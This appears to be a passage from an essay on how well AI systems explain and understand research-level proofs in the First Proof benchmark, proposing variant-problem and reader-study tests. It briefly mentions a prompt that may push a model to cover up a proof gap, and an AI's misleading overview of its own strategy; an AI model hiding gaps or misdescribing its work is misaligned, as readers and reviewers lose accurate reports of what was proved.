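Only one of ProofCouncil's ten solutions in the third batch was wrong, but about a third had negative scores for exposition, so at least two correct proofs were badly explained. Proving a claim and explaining it are separate abilities in these systems.

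### Do people meet the same standard?

Many mathematicians also write badly. Tao shows the frustrated notes he wrote as a young man all over a page of a 1991 paper by Jean Bourgain. Greene and McCoy say they laid out their own solution "somewhat in reverse". Referees for Problem 1 thought OpenAI's entry was perhaps slightly better written than the average human paper, but they criticised its lack of citations.

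First Proof's grading makes it hard to compare AI and human exposition directly. Some human authors in the second batch revised their solutions after an expert had checked them, but the AI systems had one attempt and no feedback. The organisers also didn't include the human proofs among the anonymised AI ones for grading, so there are no human scores to compare with. An easy fix would be to grade the original human drafts alongside the AI proofs, under their own animal pseudonyms.

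People also recombine old ideas without knowing it. While working on what he considered his most creative idea, Bessis discovered that it was essentially equivalent to an existing construction in another branch of mathematics. He now suspects that much published research consists of connecting results already in the literature. It would therefore be unfair to say that an AI system doesn't understand a proof just because the proof combines old ideas.

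It still seems easier to learn how a human mathematician reached a result than how an AI system did. Tao gradually learned how Bourgain thought by struggling through his papers, and he later sought those papers out. Readers can also ask a human author what the main idea was and which approaches failed. AI companies share much less about how their systems reached a result. According to Leech and colleagues, OpenAI released summaries of the model's attempts for only ten of its October results, and even those were compressed.

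### Bad writing or bad understanding?

A badly explained proof can mean that the system doesn't understand the mathematics or that it merely writes badly. The second batch contains some evidence for both.

Sarkar's problem on the contractible space is the best evidence that the weakness in AI solutions is often just the writing. All three systems based on ChatGPT 5.5 Pro found valid counterexamples, but their write-ups varied in quality. One referee said ProofCouncil's solution came closest to imitating a real mathematician's writing. The UCLA system's solution was far too long and never defined one of its main terms, and a referee called it the "least like a mathematician". The base model was the same, so the difference must come mainly from the harness or from chance, and the UCLA write-up doesn't show that ChatGPT 5.5 Pro failed to understand the problem.

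Prompts matter as well. For the second batch, OpenAI asked its model for complete and rigorous proofs, careful citations and a structure of lemmas and theorems, but not for the main idea or an overview. It also told the model "do not return until a complete proof is achieved", which may encourage a model to cover up a gap it can't fill.

The attempts at Guth's problem and the matroid problem, however, left out the hard part of the proof, and better writing could not have fixed that. They failed to prove the claims, whether or not they also show a lack of understanding.

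Two other cases are more puzzling. On Problem 5, OpenAI's entry called one property the "key point" of the proof, and the difficulty did lie there, but the entry handled that point by misquoting a published result. The model could apparently identify the step that mattered but not carry it out. On Problem 1, a referee judged one of ProofCouncil's overviews of its own strategy to be at best misleading and at worst false, although every technical detail was correct. A person who wrote this would seem to have found a proof without being able to explain how it works.

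Polished writing can mislead readers too. Tao points out that human authors leave signs of difficulty in their papers, such as an apologetic remark or a lemma written with unusual care, and readers can tell from these where to slow down. AI editing can remove such signs and leave a proof that is "easy to read and hard to learn from". So exposition scores might rise without readers learning any more from the proofs.

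### Studies of how models reason

Few studies have had mathematicians examine AI reasoning closely. In an early attempt, described in *Evaluating Gemini 2.5 Deep Think's math capabilities*, Epoch AI paid two professional mathematicians to use and comment on the model, which was current in 2025. Epoch AI concluded from the model's FrontierMath results that the model had improved in background knowledge and in carrying out complex calculations. It acknowledged that it could say little about whether the model could make interesting conjectures, generalise results, or apply a technique from one field to an apparently unrelated one. Sauer's observation suggests that AI could do the last of these by October 2026.

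*AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026) compares AI proofs with those in Thomas Heath's edition of Euclid. It separates real differences in a proof's route from differences in its level of detail, and both from errors. An AI judge made the first classification, and two of the study's authors with mathematical training checked it. They confirmed 26 of the 29 errors the judge had reported. The other three reports were wrong because the judge had marked the AI proofs down for omitting a case that Heath covers but the statement does not require.

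Those three mistakes are a warning to anyone who grades research proofs by comparing them with a human solution. A proof that omits part of the author's version may be incomplete, or it may not need that part. Euclid's propositions are elementary and very familiar, so the study provides little evidence about research. But its three categories would be useful for First Proof, whose referees had to describe in their own words how each solution differed from the human one.

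### Tests that could tell more

One way to test whether a system understands a problem it has solved is to change the problem. The problem's author could write three variants: one where the same argument still works, one where the argument needs a new step, and one where the statement is false. With the tree problem, for instance, the author could allow two exceptional points instead of one and ask which step of the proof fails, if any.

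Suppose two systems each solve eight of ten original problems:

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Original problems | 8 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Same argument works | 8 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| New step needed | 6 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| False statements recognised | 9 of 10 | 2 of 10 |

Systems A and B would score the same on an ordinary benchmark, but A seems able to identify what its proofs depend on, and B mostly does not. Momus failed in a similar way in the second batch by applying Schwartz's theorem to distorted triangles that the theorem does not cover. Variants can turn out much harder than intended, so their writers would also need to test them on people who had solved the originals.

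Researchers could test how well a proof explains by applying Thurston's standard directly and measuring what readers learn. Problem 5 is a good candidate because it has two correct proofs that take different routes. Researchers could randomly assign mathematicians from neighbouring fields to read one proof or the other. After two hours, the readers would have to name the hardest step, find an error planted in a second copy, and solve a variant of the problem. With 20 readers per group, the experiment would reliably detect only a large difference, of about 0.9 standard deviations. It would measure how useful the text is, not what goes on inside the AI system.

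Having other AI models grade the explanations would be cheaper, but they may overlook the same faults. Idrissi (2026), in *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)*, describes asking two or three other models to find mistakes in promising AI arguments. He finds their objections useful but doesn't treat their agreement as proof, because the models' errors are not independent.

Choosing good questions is the hardest ability to test. Researchers could ask AI systems and mathematicians to propose ten questions each in the same field, then have specialists rate the questions without knowing who wrote which. Specialists would not always agree, and Epoch AI has already had to withdraw problems that its contributors had considered interesting. It would be better to measure which questions had led to useful work five or ten years later, but by then the AI systems tested would be out of date.

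AI systems have so far worked mostly on questions that people had already made famous. In *The End of Mathematics*, Litt (2026) notes that three groups found very similar proofs of one conjecture in probability at almost the same time, and that two of them disclosed using AI. He adds that the models and their users seem to be solving the same problems. In the same talk, he imagines models also building theories and making their own conjectures from about 2029, though he presents this as a story about a future to avoid, not a prediction.

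Bessis proposes a scale of mathematical intelligence, similar to the levels for self-driving cars, on which a perfect First Proof score might count as level 3 out of 10. Higher levels would require abilities such as building concepts, and he accepts that experts would have to judge these subjectively. Such a scale could stop people from mistaking a test of proofs for a test of all mathematics. But mathematicians would have to define the levels before seeing what the next systems can do, or they could keep redefining the top level so that no system reaches it.
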